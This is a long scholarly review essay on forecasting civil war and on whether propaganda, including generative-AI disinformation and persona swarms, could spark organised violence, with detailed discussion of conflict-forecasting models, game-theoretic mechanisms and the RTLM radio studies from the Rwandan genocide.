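Nine years later, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the task force model's accuracy varied a great deal over time. It peaked between 1995 and 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated fairly safe, explained only part of the decline. Two other forecasting models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar problems.

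Part of the explanation may lie in how Goldstone and colleagues chose their variables. They estimated the coefficients using only data that an analyst in 1994 would have had, but they had picked the four variables using data that ran to 2003. The four onsets that they later added to their records are a cleaner test. The model placed three of them in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four is a very small number of cases. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded more broadly that the causes of instability themselves change.

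A coefficient describes an average relationship over the years in the data, so a model fitted before 2022 has no data on the effects of generative AI. If AI-driven operations mostly raised the risk in partial democracies with factional politics, the model would still rank countries correctly but would underestimate the risk in the highest-ranked ones. If they destabilised countries that used to be safe, the model would begin to miss onsets of civil war. Neither change would be clear evidence of an effect from AI, because these models were already becoming less accurate before ChatGPT existed.

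### What newspapers add

Most standard models are better at predicting where conflict will happen than when. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mueller and Rauh (2016) point out that a forecaster in 1945 could have labelled some countries as always in conflict and the rest as always at peace, and been right more than 90% of the time since. Such a forecast could not show whether a country had become more dangerous since last year.

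Mueller and Rauh looked for a better guide to the timing of conflict in more than 700,000 articles about 185 countries, going back to 1980, from the *Economist*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same articles, to reduce this text to subjects such as conflict, economics, tourism and justice. Researchers choose the number of topics in such a model but not their content. They then calculated the share of each country's coverage that went to each topic each year. They compared each country with its own average, so that identifying a permanently violent country did not count as a successful prediction.

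Changes in the topics predicted the timing of conflict a year ahead in data not used to train the model, while most of the usual political and economic variables added little. A drop in some topics, such as court proceedings, signaled a higher risk of conflict. The method was also more likely to anticipate conflict in countries that had been fairly peaceful, such as Egypt and Libya, and raised fewer false alarms about countries where violence had subsided.

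Civil war remains hardest to forecast in countries that have long been at peace. A model that relies on past violence ranks them all as safe, and some common statistical methods drop them because their data contain no outbreak of conflict to learn from. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh tried to forecast these cases using 3.8 million articles and a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees sorted countries by their history of conflict before their news coverage, so the same change in coverage could affect the forecast differently for Iraq and for Portugal. Mueller and Rauh found that forecasting the hard cases was possible and useful for prevention.

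Forecasts can be useful even if they are wrong most of the time. Suppose a peaceful country has a 0.5% annual risk of conflict, and a model based on news reports correctly identifies the times when this risk rises tenfold. The risk at those times is 5%, so 19 of every 20 warnings are false alarms. A government might still reasonably act on such a warning if prevention were cheap.

News coverage can predict a war without causing it. Articles in the *Economist* change before a war because its correspondents notice troop movements, arrests and frightened people. Few potential rebels read it, and the war would presumably have happened even if the magazine had closed the year before. A sudden increase in disinformation could likewise be an excellent warning sign even if it had no effect on anyone.

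### The systems in use now

The best-known public system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (*VIEWS*), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. Each month it forecasts how many people will die in conflicts that involve a state, from one month to three years ahead. The inputs PRIO (2025) lists are past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions, and they don't include social media or disinformation.

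VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. For 2026 it predicted the most battle deaths in Ukraine (28,300), followed by Palestine and Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300). All ten countries on the 2026 list already had fighting, so even a perfect score would show only that VIEWS can predict how intense existing conflicts will be, not whether new ones will start. The forecasts also tend to be too low. The 2026 figure for Ukraine was less than half the 59,600 deaths recorded there in the first ten months of 2025.

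A public competition has shown how hard it is to improve on very simple methods. Thirteen research institutions submitted forecasts of monthly conflict deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, each giving probabilities for a range of outcomes. In February 2025, PRIO reported that the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of all the entries for both countries and smaller areas. Conflictology essentially forecasts that the coming months will resemble the recent past. The model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), by Randahl and Vegelius, was close behind it for countries.

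Several newer papers also support forecasting conflict from past violence. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) argues that models using only recent violence often give the most reliable forecasts, and that there are good theoretical reasons for this. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that patterns of violence in time and space are consistently the strongest predictors. Schincariol's model in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses only past death counts. It finds earlier episodes with a pattern similar to the current one and bases its forecast on what followed them, so a user can see which past cases a warning comes from.

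Richer data does not always improve forecasts. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) grouped violent events in Africa into chains of related fighting and found that standard background indicators did not help predict how large a chain would become. This finding applies to the size of conflicts, not their onset. Background conditions may matter more for predicting onset, because there is no recent violence to base a forecast on.

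Other researchers are still adding information to forecasts. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) applies language models to the news reports behind UCDP's records in order to forecast onset, escalation and the end of fighting. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) uses VIEWS as its benchmark over the year to July 2025. Forecasts of deaths can include violence other than civil conflict. In DynAttn's test data, Mexico had the sixth-highest death toll, at 10,029, and most killings there come from fighting among drug cartels.

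Social media has a much smaller place in this work. *NLP Case Study on Predicting the Before and After* (2024) used posts from Twitter and Reddit, and concluded that online interactions can predict escalation in the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Hamas and Israel. Both wars were already known to have escalated, so a fair test would also need the many occasions when users became just as hostile and no war followed. A rise in angry posts before an invasion could be a reaction to news of troops at the border just as easily as a sign that the platforms are "a catalyst for conflicts", as the paper calls them.

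No published model appears to predict the onset of civil conflict better by including a measure of disinformation. Researchers could fairly easily test whether such a measure improves forecasts for the period before generative AI, because V-Dem's expert ratings of disinformation go back to 2000. They could add these ratings to a model that already includes recent violence and political institutions.

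### Forecasts for the United States

Barbara Walter, a political scientist who had served on the task force, applied its findings to the United States in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022). She argued that the two best warning signs are a government between democracy and autocracy and political factions based on identity, and that the country was showing both. She thought the greatest danger comes from a once dominant group that is losing status. She called social media an accelerant because it spreads fear and helps extremists find each other. She expected a modern American civil war to consist of bombings, assassinations and militia attacks rather than battles between armies like those of 1861.

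Walter put the risk for countries with both warning signs at about 4% a year, or about a third over a decade if nothing changes. That is roughly consistent with the task force's record, in which instability of any kind followed about 7% of warnings. It is harder to say whether the United States belongs in that group. The Polity project, which rates countries from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), lowered the United States to +5 for 2020, just inside the middle range, and restored it to +8 for 2021.

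Classing a country as a partial democracy with factionalism greatly raises its estimated risk of civil war. Fearon and Laitin estimated a rich country's risk at 1% per decade, or about 0.1% a year. The task force estimated that the odds of civil war are about 16 times higher in a partial democracy with factionalism than in a full democracy. Applied to the rich country, that would raise its annual risk to 1.6%, or 15% over a decade. But Goldstone and colleagues classed every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy. Their data therefore contained almost no wealthy partial democracies with factionalism, and the 15% figure assumes that factionalism has the same effect in America as it did in much poorer states with weaker police and armies.

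Organised violence has also occurred in wealthy democracies, however. The task force's list of ethnic wars includes the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, because of the conflict in Northern Ireland.

The Irish writer Fintan O'Toole objected to this kind of warning on other grounds in *Beware Prophecies of Civil War* (2021), an essay about a similar book by Stephen Marche. He recalled that people in Ireland in the early 1970s expected a full civil war that never came. He argued that such prophecies are themselves dangerous, because people who believe war is inevitable have a reason to arm first.

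Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a civil war. A few militia attacks that killed 30 people in a year might meet UCDP's definition of a civil conflict, but most Americans would probably not call them a civil war. In *One without the Other*, Gleditsch (2022) objects that calling an event "possible" implies only that its probability is not exactly zero or one, and he asks forecasters to state the event, the dates and the odds. Even then, people may disagree about whether the event happened. In 2008 the researchers Bryan Caplan and Raphael Franck bet on whether terrorism and riots would kill more than 500 people in France over the next ten years, and in 2018 they still could not agree on the outcome.

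The absence of a civil war in the United States since Walter's book came out is also only weak evidence against her forecast. If the risk were 4% a year, the chance of five years without a civil war would be about 82%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 99.5%.

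## Theories of how messages lead to organised violence

Researchers can use a forecasting model to identify a dangerous country without knowing how a message could start a war there. Four of the explanations that theorists have proposed apply directly to propaganda. Propaganda could make leaders misjudge who would win, convince people that others are about to act, make one community fear an attack by another, or spread a hatred that politicians find useful. These explanations differ in who has to receive the message and how many of those people have to believe it.

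### Disagreement about who would win

Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why two rational sides would fail to reach one. He was writing about wars between states, but the reasoning also applies to a government and a rebel group.

Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute a province's revenue, worth 1 in total. Both think the rebels have a 40% chance of winning all of it, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the rebels, who should accept any larger share. It is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the government, which should be willing to give up any share smaller than 0.5. Every deal that gives the rebels between 0.3 and 0.5 is better than war for both. In general, if p is the rebels' chance of winning and fighting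 costs the rebels c₁ and the government c₂, these deals give the rebels between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

Now suppose the rebels put their chance of winning at 0.55 and the government puts it at 0.30. The rebels want at least 0.45 and the government will offer at most 0.40, so no deal satisfies both. War becomes possible when the disagreement, here 0.25, exceeds the two sides' combined costs, here 0.20.

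The effect of propaganda therefore depends on how close the two sides already are to that point. If the rebels' estimate had started at 0.45, both sides would have accepted a share between 0.35 and 0.40, and a faked wave of popular support that raised the estimate to 0.55 would have destroyed the deal. If it had started at 0.35, the same increase would still have left room for a deal. Only a few commanders would have to believe the message, but one side would have to believe it more than the other. If both sides believed it equally, the range of possible deals would shift in the rebels' favour.

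Fearon allowed that leaders might come to believe nationalist rhetoric about their own soldiers' courage, but he considered this irrational. Rational leaders disagree because each side knows things the other does not, such as how long its population would support a war. Both sides could gain by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or to hide its strength. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such talk as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians by announcing that its army was good, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

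In Fearon's model, an announcement that requires no sacrifice has no effect, because a weak side would make the same one. Leaders learn more from acts that do require sacrifice, such as mobilising troops. So threats and boasts between the two sides' leaders should matter little, however many AI can write.

Propaganda aimed at ordinary followers could still block a deal. Fearon noted that princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and that the rise of nationalism made this much harder for later leaders. A rebel leader might privately accept 0.38 but be unable to sign if the fighters would shoot anyone who accepted less than half. War could then follow even if both leaderships agreed about who would win. Propaganda could also work through Fearon's other main explanation, that neither side can be sure the other will keep its promises. Rebels who disarm lose the means to enforce the deal,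 so a forged order to arrest them once they have disarmed could be enough to keep them fighting.

*Propaganda and conflict* (Sekeris, 2025) models two sides that can arm, negotiate or fight, and can manipulate information. If war would be very destructive, they arm to get a better deal. If it would do little damage, they never reach peace, and they arm to raise their troops' morale and fighting efficiency. At levels of destruction between these, peace and war each occur with some probability. Both sides would be better off if nobody could manipulate information, but they have an incentive to invest in propaganda.

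Fearon's arithmetic also suggests that a disagreement about who would win is less likely to lead to war when fighting is more costly. If fighting cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the rebels who put their chance at 0.55 would settle for 0.35 and the government would offer up to 0.50, which leaves plenty of room for a deal.

The theory would be seriously weakened if private records showed that the two sides' estimates usually matched when civil wars began, and that neither leadership was afraid of its followers or of broken promises. A single case isn't enough to test it. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

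### Expecting others to act

Many people will join a riot or an uprising only if enough others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of participants they must see before joining in violence, and these thresholds run from 1 to 100. Nobody starts, because nobody has a threshold of 0. Then someone posts a fabricated video of a local man attacking a police station. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one participant and joins in. There now seem to be two, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are taking part.

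If one person's threshold rises from 2 to 3, the video still brings out the first person, but the apparent number of participants then stays at two and nobody else joins. One person takes part instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen by only 0.01, too little for any survey of the crowd's mood to detect. If the propagandist invents a second participant, the apparent number reaches three, both people with a threshold of 3 join, and everyone else follows.

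The example assumes that everyone sees the same number, that thresholds stay fixed, and that a stranger in a video influences people as much as a friend does. It also fits a riot much better than a rebellion, because a riot needs a crowd for one evening, while an armed group has to keep its members for months after they learn how many people really joined. The model may apply to soldiers deciding whether to desert, because an army that dissolves in two days is hard to reassemble even if the first reports of desertion were false.

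A message can coordinate people who do not believe it. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) models citizens who want to support a government that performs well but also want to be on the same side as everyone else. In the model, propaganda exaggerates the government's performance. Citizens who recognise the exaggeration may still act as if it were true, because they expect others to believe it. Similarly, a militiaman who doubts that the army has ordered an attack may still join the attack if he thinks his neighbours believe the order is real.

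A public message can also suggest that an attack will go unpunished. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) sets out a theory of divide-and-conquer in which an aggressor attacks one group and the other groups then decide whether to resist. Propaganda presents the victim as a special case and assures the others that the aggressor has no quarrel with them, while counter-propaganda presents the attack as part of a wider plan. Under some conditions, the propaganda persuades the other groups not to resist, which makes possible attacks that would not otherwise occur. Researchers have considered a related explanation for the role of hate radio in Rwanda in 1994, where broadcasts indicated that the authorities backed the killing.

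If messages lead to violence by coordinating people rather than simply persuading them, a message that everyone knows everyone has heard should have much more effect than the same message delivered privately to each person. Its effect should also grow faster than the share of neighbours who hear it, at least up to a point. If private messages worked just as well, or each extra listener added the same small amount of violence, persuasion would be the better explanation.

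### Fear of being attacked first

Two communities can fight even though both prefer peace. Suppose each of two villages gains 10 from lasting peace and 6 from attacking while the other stays peaceful. Each loses 5 if both attack, and 20 if only the other attacks. Let q be the chance that the other village attacks. Staying peaceful is then worth 10 − 30q on average, and attacking is worth 6 − 11q. Attacking is better once q exceeds 4/19, or about 21%.

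A village could therefore strike first even if it thought there was a 75% chance that its neighbours meant no harm. A rumour that raised its suspicion from 15% to 25% would be enough. If the neighbours then saw men sharpening machetes, their own suspicion would rise, this time because of real preparations for violence.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel, in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish predatory attacks, made for gain, from pre-emptive attacks, made out of fear of being attacked. They find that weapons deter war when both sides have the same information, but that more weapons can make peace either easier or harder to sustain when the two sides assess the situation differently. The villages have only a pre-emptive motive, because a successful attack is worth less to them than peace. If rifles doubled their loss from a surprise attack to 40 and changed nothing else,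 a suspicion of just over 10% would be enough for a first strike.

Fearon was sceptical of explanations based on mutual fear, because they rarely consider why frightened people don't just talk to each other. One answer is that a village planning a massacre would also send friendly messages, so a reassurance is convincing only if it involves some sacrifice or risk, such as paying compensation or sending elders unarmed. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, models such reassurances between groups that have only a noisy memory of their last encounter. In their model, private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start but does not shorten a conflict that has already begun. If the messages may leak, the groups can end up in a lasting peace or a lasting conflict, and leaked failures prolong stalemates. A fabricated recording in which an elder admits that the offer was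 a trick might do the same damage as a real leak.

Fear would be a poor explanation if attackers mostly chose victims who plainly could not attack them, or if people who believed the rumours mostly fled or built barricades. Fighting between two villages could grow into a civil conflict if the army sided with one village and the other village formed a rebel group in response.

### Hatred as a political product

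Glaeser (2005), in *The Political Economy of Hatred*, treats hatred as something politicians supply and voters accept. He defines it as a willingness to pay to harm members of another group. In his model, politicians first decide whether to spread a story that a minority is dangerous. Voters hear it, decide whether to check it and whether to protect themselves, and then vote. The story helps politicians if their opponents' policies would benefit the minority. Opponents of redistribution therefore have a reason to stir up hatred of poor minorities, and supporters have a reason to stir up hatred of rich ones.

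Repetition matters more than truth in this model because most voters gain nothing from checking. A farmer who never meets anyone from the minority loses nothing by believing a lie about them, while a shopkeeper who sells to them could lose customers. Glaeser concluded that hatred spreads most easily against groups that are politically relevant but socially isolated. His main example is the American South, where the Populists of the 1880s proposed redistribution that would have helped poor black and white people. Their opponents used racial hatred to discredit it. When left-wing southern politicians later adopted anti-black policies themselves, their opponents had less to gain from spreading hatred, and racial demagoguery declined.

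These cases illustrate the theory rather than test it, since Glaeser could choose which episodes to discuss. The model also stops at votes and policies, so it doesn't explain how armed groups form. Fearon and Laitin's findings suggest that ethnic antagonism is too common to explain where they form. Hatred could contribute indirectly by bringing to power a government that removes the minority from office, since groups that have recently lost power are especially likely to rebel.

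Glaeser took the division into groups as given. Horz's *Identity Propaganda* (2023) starts from the observation that elites often use propaganda to change how people see themselves. According to Horz, research has generally found such propaganda effective at mobilising citizens but has done little to explain what shapes its content. If a speech can make farmers and herders who used to vote together see themselves as rival peoples, politicians have more targets than in Glaeser's model.

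Glaeser's theory would be weaker if politicians spread hatred of groups that had no stake in the issues dividing the parties, or if hatred rose and fell with real crimes instead of with campaigns. His account of why voters believe hateful stories about a minority would be wrong if people who traded with its members every day believed the stories as readily as people who never met them.

### What AI would change

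For leaders, the main danger is that visible support becomes a worse guide to real support. A rebel commander might mistake thousands of fake sympathisers for potential recruits. A government used to fake accounts might make the opposite mistake, dismissing a real movement as bots and offering it too little. Either error would widen the disagreement about who would win. However, commanders also have informers and can count the men who turn up for training, so they have much better information that could correct a false impression.

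AI seems best suited to coordinating people through a fake crowd. Fake participants cost almost nothing, so an operator who doesn't know where the gaps in a crowd's thresholds are can create fifty participants and probably fill most of the gaps. People who know this may stop counting strangers online, which would also make it harder for real participants to draw them in. Personalised messages are a poor tool for coordination, though many people consider them AI's great advantage. If everyone receives a different message in private, nobody knows what the others have heard. A fake crowd in a village's group chat is more useful because each member knows the others see it too.

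Rumours that work through fear depend on speed, since they only have to be believed until someone acts on them. Minutes after a real shooting, an attacker could use a clone of a local commander's voice to put out a false warning before anyone could check it. The warning would still have to sound convincing to local people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cautions that a model can write grammatical sentences in an African language without being persuasive in that setting, and that performance in these languages is uneven. The shortage of data behind this problem also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking. Attackers can work around it by switching to a colonial language or hiring local speakers.

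AI makes hateful stories easier to produce but also easier to check. Glaeser considered the effect of earlier communication technology ambiguous for the same reason. Cheap newsprint may have helped hatred of Jews and black Americans to soar in the late nineteenth century, while better information made such stories easier to expose. A free chatbot makes checking easier but does not give the farmer in the example any reason to check.

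### The AI swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues make the most developed case that AI would add something new. They begin by arguing that one operator could run a swarm of thousands of personas at once, at all hours and on several platforms. Investigators have not yet documented such a swarm at scale.

The argument also depends on platforms failing to detect the fake networks. Platforms usually find them by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, and personas with their own slang, photographs and posting times would be harder to detect this way. That advantage may not last, because defenders can simulate swarms of such personas and use them to improve their detectors. Schroeder and colleagues describe a continuing arms race in which defenders aim to make attacks harder to carry out rather than to stop them all.

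If the personas go unnoticed, they can introduce the same claim into separate communities, so that unrelated people seem to have reached it independently. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus. They expect people to respond to it because peers influence people's opinions more than evidence does, and people overestimate how informative the apparent agreement is.

That error could be large. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that soldiers massacred people in the next district, and then three accounts report it. If the accounts are independent, and each is three times as likely to report a massacre that happened as one that didn't, the odds rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of about 59%. If one operator runs all three and would have posted the story whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 5%. A reader who can't tell the difference may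 come to expect a war because of three fake accounts. But a reader who assumes that all such accounts are fake will stay at 5% even when the witnesses are real.

The last step, from belief to action, has the least support. Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms "may tip norms into action" and suggest that agents could work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins. They cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which online groups had to agree on a name for a picture. A committed minority of about a quarter could get the whole group to switch to a different name. The participants risked almost nothing by switching, whereas someone who joins an armed group may be killed.

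Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims" and focus mainly on democracy, not civil war. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* extends the argument to Mali and Ethiopia and suggests that automated manipulation could incite political violence and weaken peace negotiations. It presents this as a possible future. Mali was chosen because conditions there make serious harm especially likely, so the case is little evidence of how often such harm would occur elsewhere.

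### Whether supply is what limits propaganda

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Falsehoods were already abundant, free and easy to make, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of very active users consumed most of the misinformation, and they sought it out because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. If demand limits consumption, most additional misinformation will go unread. Attention is also finite, and reaching people is much harder than producing content.

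They were no more worried about quality or personalisation. Propagandists had long been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop, but often didn't bother. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would tip the balance towards misinformation only if it increased misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. There was only weak evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive.

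Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, revisited the argument after the 2024 elections and concluded that AI had mattered much less than many people had predicted. They cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects. If that much advertising hardly changes votes, even though changing a vote takes little effort or risk, more advertising seems unlikely to persuade people to risk their lives.

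Both sides could find support in the case of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts during the American election of 2016. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to human operators being slow and expensive, which AI could change. The demand argument suggests instead that people who wanted such content found it and the rest ignored it. If a faster operation reached people just as poorly, that would settle the matter in favour of the demand argument.

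The demand argument is weaker for violence than for elections. Misinformation is concentrated among a few distrustful partisans, which is reassuring when millions of votes decide the outcome. It is less reassuring for rebellions, because a few hundred people can keep one going, and some of them may belong to that small group.

Demand can also change within hours. After a shooting in a divided town, residents want to know whether the other side will attack, and there may be no reliable reporter within a day's travel. The many falsehoods already circulating are then of little use to a propagandist, because residents want news about their own street in their own language. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also covers only broadly democratic systems.

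They also left aside the possibility that chatbots could befriend people on a large scale and mislead them later, which they considered entirely speculative in 2023. This is close to what a swarm would do, and it could avoid the cost of reaching people, since a persona in a group needs no advertisements. But the persona would still need an account that platforms don't block, invitations to private groups and, in a village where everyone knows everyone, an explanation of who it was.

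Limited internet access restricts reach even more. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* reports estimates that 36% of people in the African region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was still the most common source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed. But the people online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whom others listen to. If a radio host repeats an invented story, listeners lose any clues that a machine wrote it, and an online correction may never reach them. Journalists and policymakers who judge public feeling by social media may also mistake a fake consensus for national opinion.

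The demand argument is stronger against some of the four theories than others. It counts heavily against a sudden rise in hatred, because people's loyalties and dislikes are hard to change. The other three theories mostly require a change in what people think is happening or about to happen, and such beliefs can shift quickly. Simon and Altay themselves note that people promptly accepted that Ukraine was at war in 2022, because they trusted the journalists who reported it. For these three theories, the main difficulty is therefore gaining people's trust, which a new fake account does not have.

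Propagandists can gain trust by spreading AI-generated material through real people. Software drafts and translates the material, and influencers, activists or members of the diaspora choose what to share under their own names. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* considers these mixed operations a more immediate risk than autonomous swarms. Relying on people makes the danger more plausible but reduces AI's contribution to it. Ethiopia's government had already organised a "media army" of supporters and paid influencers, and a network like that could spread rumours its members had written themselves.

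## Studies of radio

Hills keep radio signals from reaching some villages but not others, which creates a kind of natural experiment that studies of whole countries lack. Economists have used this variation to study broadcasts that called for murder, urged rebels to surrender or preached reconciliation. None of these studies measures the onset of a civil conflict, but a few measure killing, which research on propaganda rarely does.

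### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

The best-known case is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded in 1993. Between April and July 1994, the army, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority while RTLM called for their extermination.

The war began almost three years before RTLM's first broadcast, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda in October 1990. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane in April 1994, Hutu extremists seized the government, and nearly every branch of the state helped to organise the killing. A study of RTLM can therefore show whether radio drew more people into a genocide that the state was already organising, but not whether radio can start a civil conflict.

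*Propaganda and Conflict: Evidence from the Rwandan Genocide* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) first estimated where people could hear the radio station RTLM. The station had one transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and another in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used radio engineers' software to predict whether an ordinary receiver would pick up the signal in each 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village's area that had reception.

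Mount Muhe stands in the region where the extremists had their political base and where few Tutsi lived, so simply comparing villages with good and bad reception would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared each village only with others in the same commune, a district of about a dozen villages, and adjusted for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to stand in the way, and they were unrelated to the other village traits he had data on.

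No reliable count of deaths exists for each village, so he measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in gacaca, the local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects. About 77,000 people faced charges of organising or leading attacks, which he called militia violence. Another 433,000 faced charges of killing or assault as ordinary civilians, which he called individual violence.

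He then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of prosecutions in a village depends on its radio coverage, the adjustments above and its commune. The coefficient on coverage was about 0.5, which means that a village with full coverage had roughly 65% more prosecutions than a similar village with none (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). Few villages differed that much. A more typical difference of one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points of coverage, raised prosecutions by 12–13%.

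Militia violence hardly changed with coverage when coverage was low, but increased sharply once most of a village could hear the station. Theories of coordination predict this pattern, but the estimates at each level of coverage are imprecise, so it is only suggestive.

Yanagizawa-Drott also tested whether violence spread from villages that could hear RTLM to villages that could not. An increase of one standard deviation in radio coverage among people within 10 kilometres raised militia violence by about 48%. Coverage further away made no difference, and individual violence did not spread. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that militia violence spread because groups of young militiamen drove in from surrounding areas to lead the larger attacks. One killer recalled their enthusiasm as the hardest pressure on local men.

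To estimate the station's total effect, he used the equations to calculate how many prosecutions there would have been if no village had had radio coverage. He repeated this 500 times with slightly different coefficients to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, averaged the results and scaled them up to the whole country.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
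| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 (6,000 directly, 16,000 through neighbouring villages) | 29% |
| Individual | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total (rounded) | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

More than half of the 51,000 comes from individual violence, for which the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Most of the rest comes from the spread of violence between villages, where the true coefficient could plausibly be as low as a quarter of the estimate. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have replaced RTLM if it had gone off the air. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of about 50,000 deaths is weaker still, because it assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

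The evidence that RTLM had some effect is stronger than the evidence for the size of that effect. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so it is unlikely that villages with good radio reception were simply more violent or better at prosecuting people. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, which did not depend on the courts, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had also lost more children, including adult children. This pattern appeared only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly among sons, whom the killers targeted more often.

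### What the perpetrators said

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular view that radio drove the genocide. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, reports his survey of 210 confessed and convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85% said no. None named radio as the main reason for joining. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, often by going from house to house.

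The perpetrators' answers may be inaccurate, since perpetrators have reasons to blame the authorities and people often misjudge what influenced them. But even accurate answers wouldn't contradict Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that 10% of participation was due to RTLM, since 15% of those who answered Straus's question said that radio had led them to take part. A man whose recruiter had listened to RTLM could also truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, even if the recruiter would not have come without the broadcast. The perpetrators who credited the radio had committed more violence and were more often leaders, which fits the larger effect on militias. One of them told Straus that without the radio "people would not have gone into the attacks", and Yanagizawa (2009), an early draft of the study, opens with this interview.

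Straus also pointed out that the timing was wrong for radio to have been the main cause. Most of the killing took place in April 1994, whereas the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. The international court that convicted RTLM's founders listed only about ten cases in which the station named a person or place that killers then attacked. Even twenty times as many would be a small fraction of the violence. However, only four of the court's 34 transcripts are known to come from the first month of the genocide, so there is very little record of what listeners heard during the worst of the killing.

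His argument about geography is a less convincing objection to Yanagizawa-Drott's later study. Straus compared several possible maps of RTLM's range with when violence began in different regions, and found no good match. But regional differences reflect many things besides radio, such as local support for the ruling party, and Yanagizawa-Drott removed them by comparing villages within communes. Straus also drew attention to a real uncertainty about the signal. A radio technician had testified that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, while Yanagizawa-Drott used a government agency's figure of 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, the predicted coverage is wrong for much of the country.

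Straus thought RTLM had prompted some attacks around Kigali, coordinated local elites and shown people that the extremists were in charge, but in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) he kept to the view that its effects were marginal and conditional. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) noted that an average effect across villages can't disprove his main point, that the broadcasts mattered only because violence was already under way. Every village in the comparison was in a country at war whose government wanted Tutsi dead, so the study can't show what RTLM might have done in peacetime.

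### Reception and listening

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objected that Yanagizawa-Drott had measured where people could receive RTLM at home, not who listened to it. Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American group that campaigns for free speech. The group therefore has a stake in the question of how much harm speech does, but readers can judge the argument on its merits.

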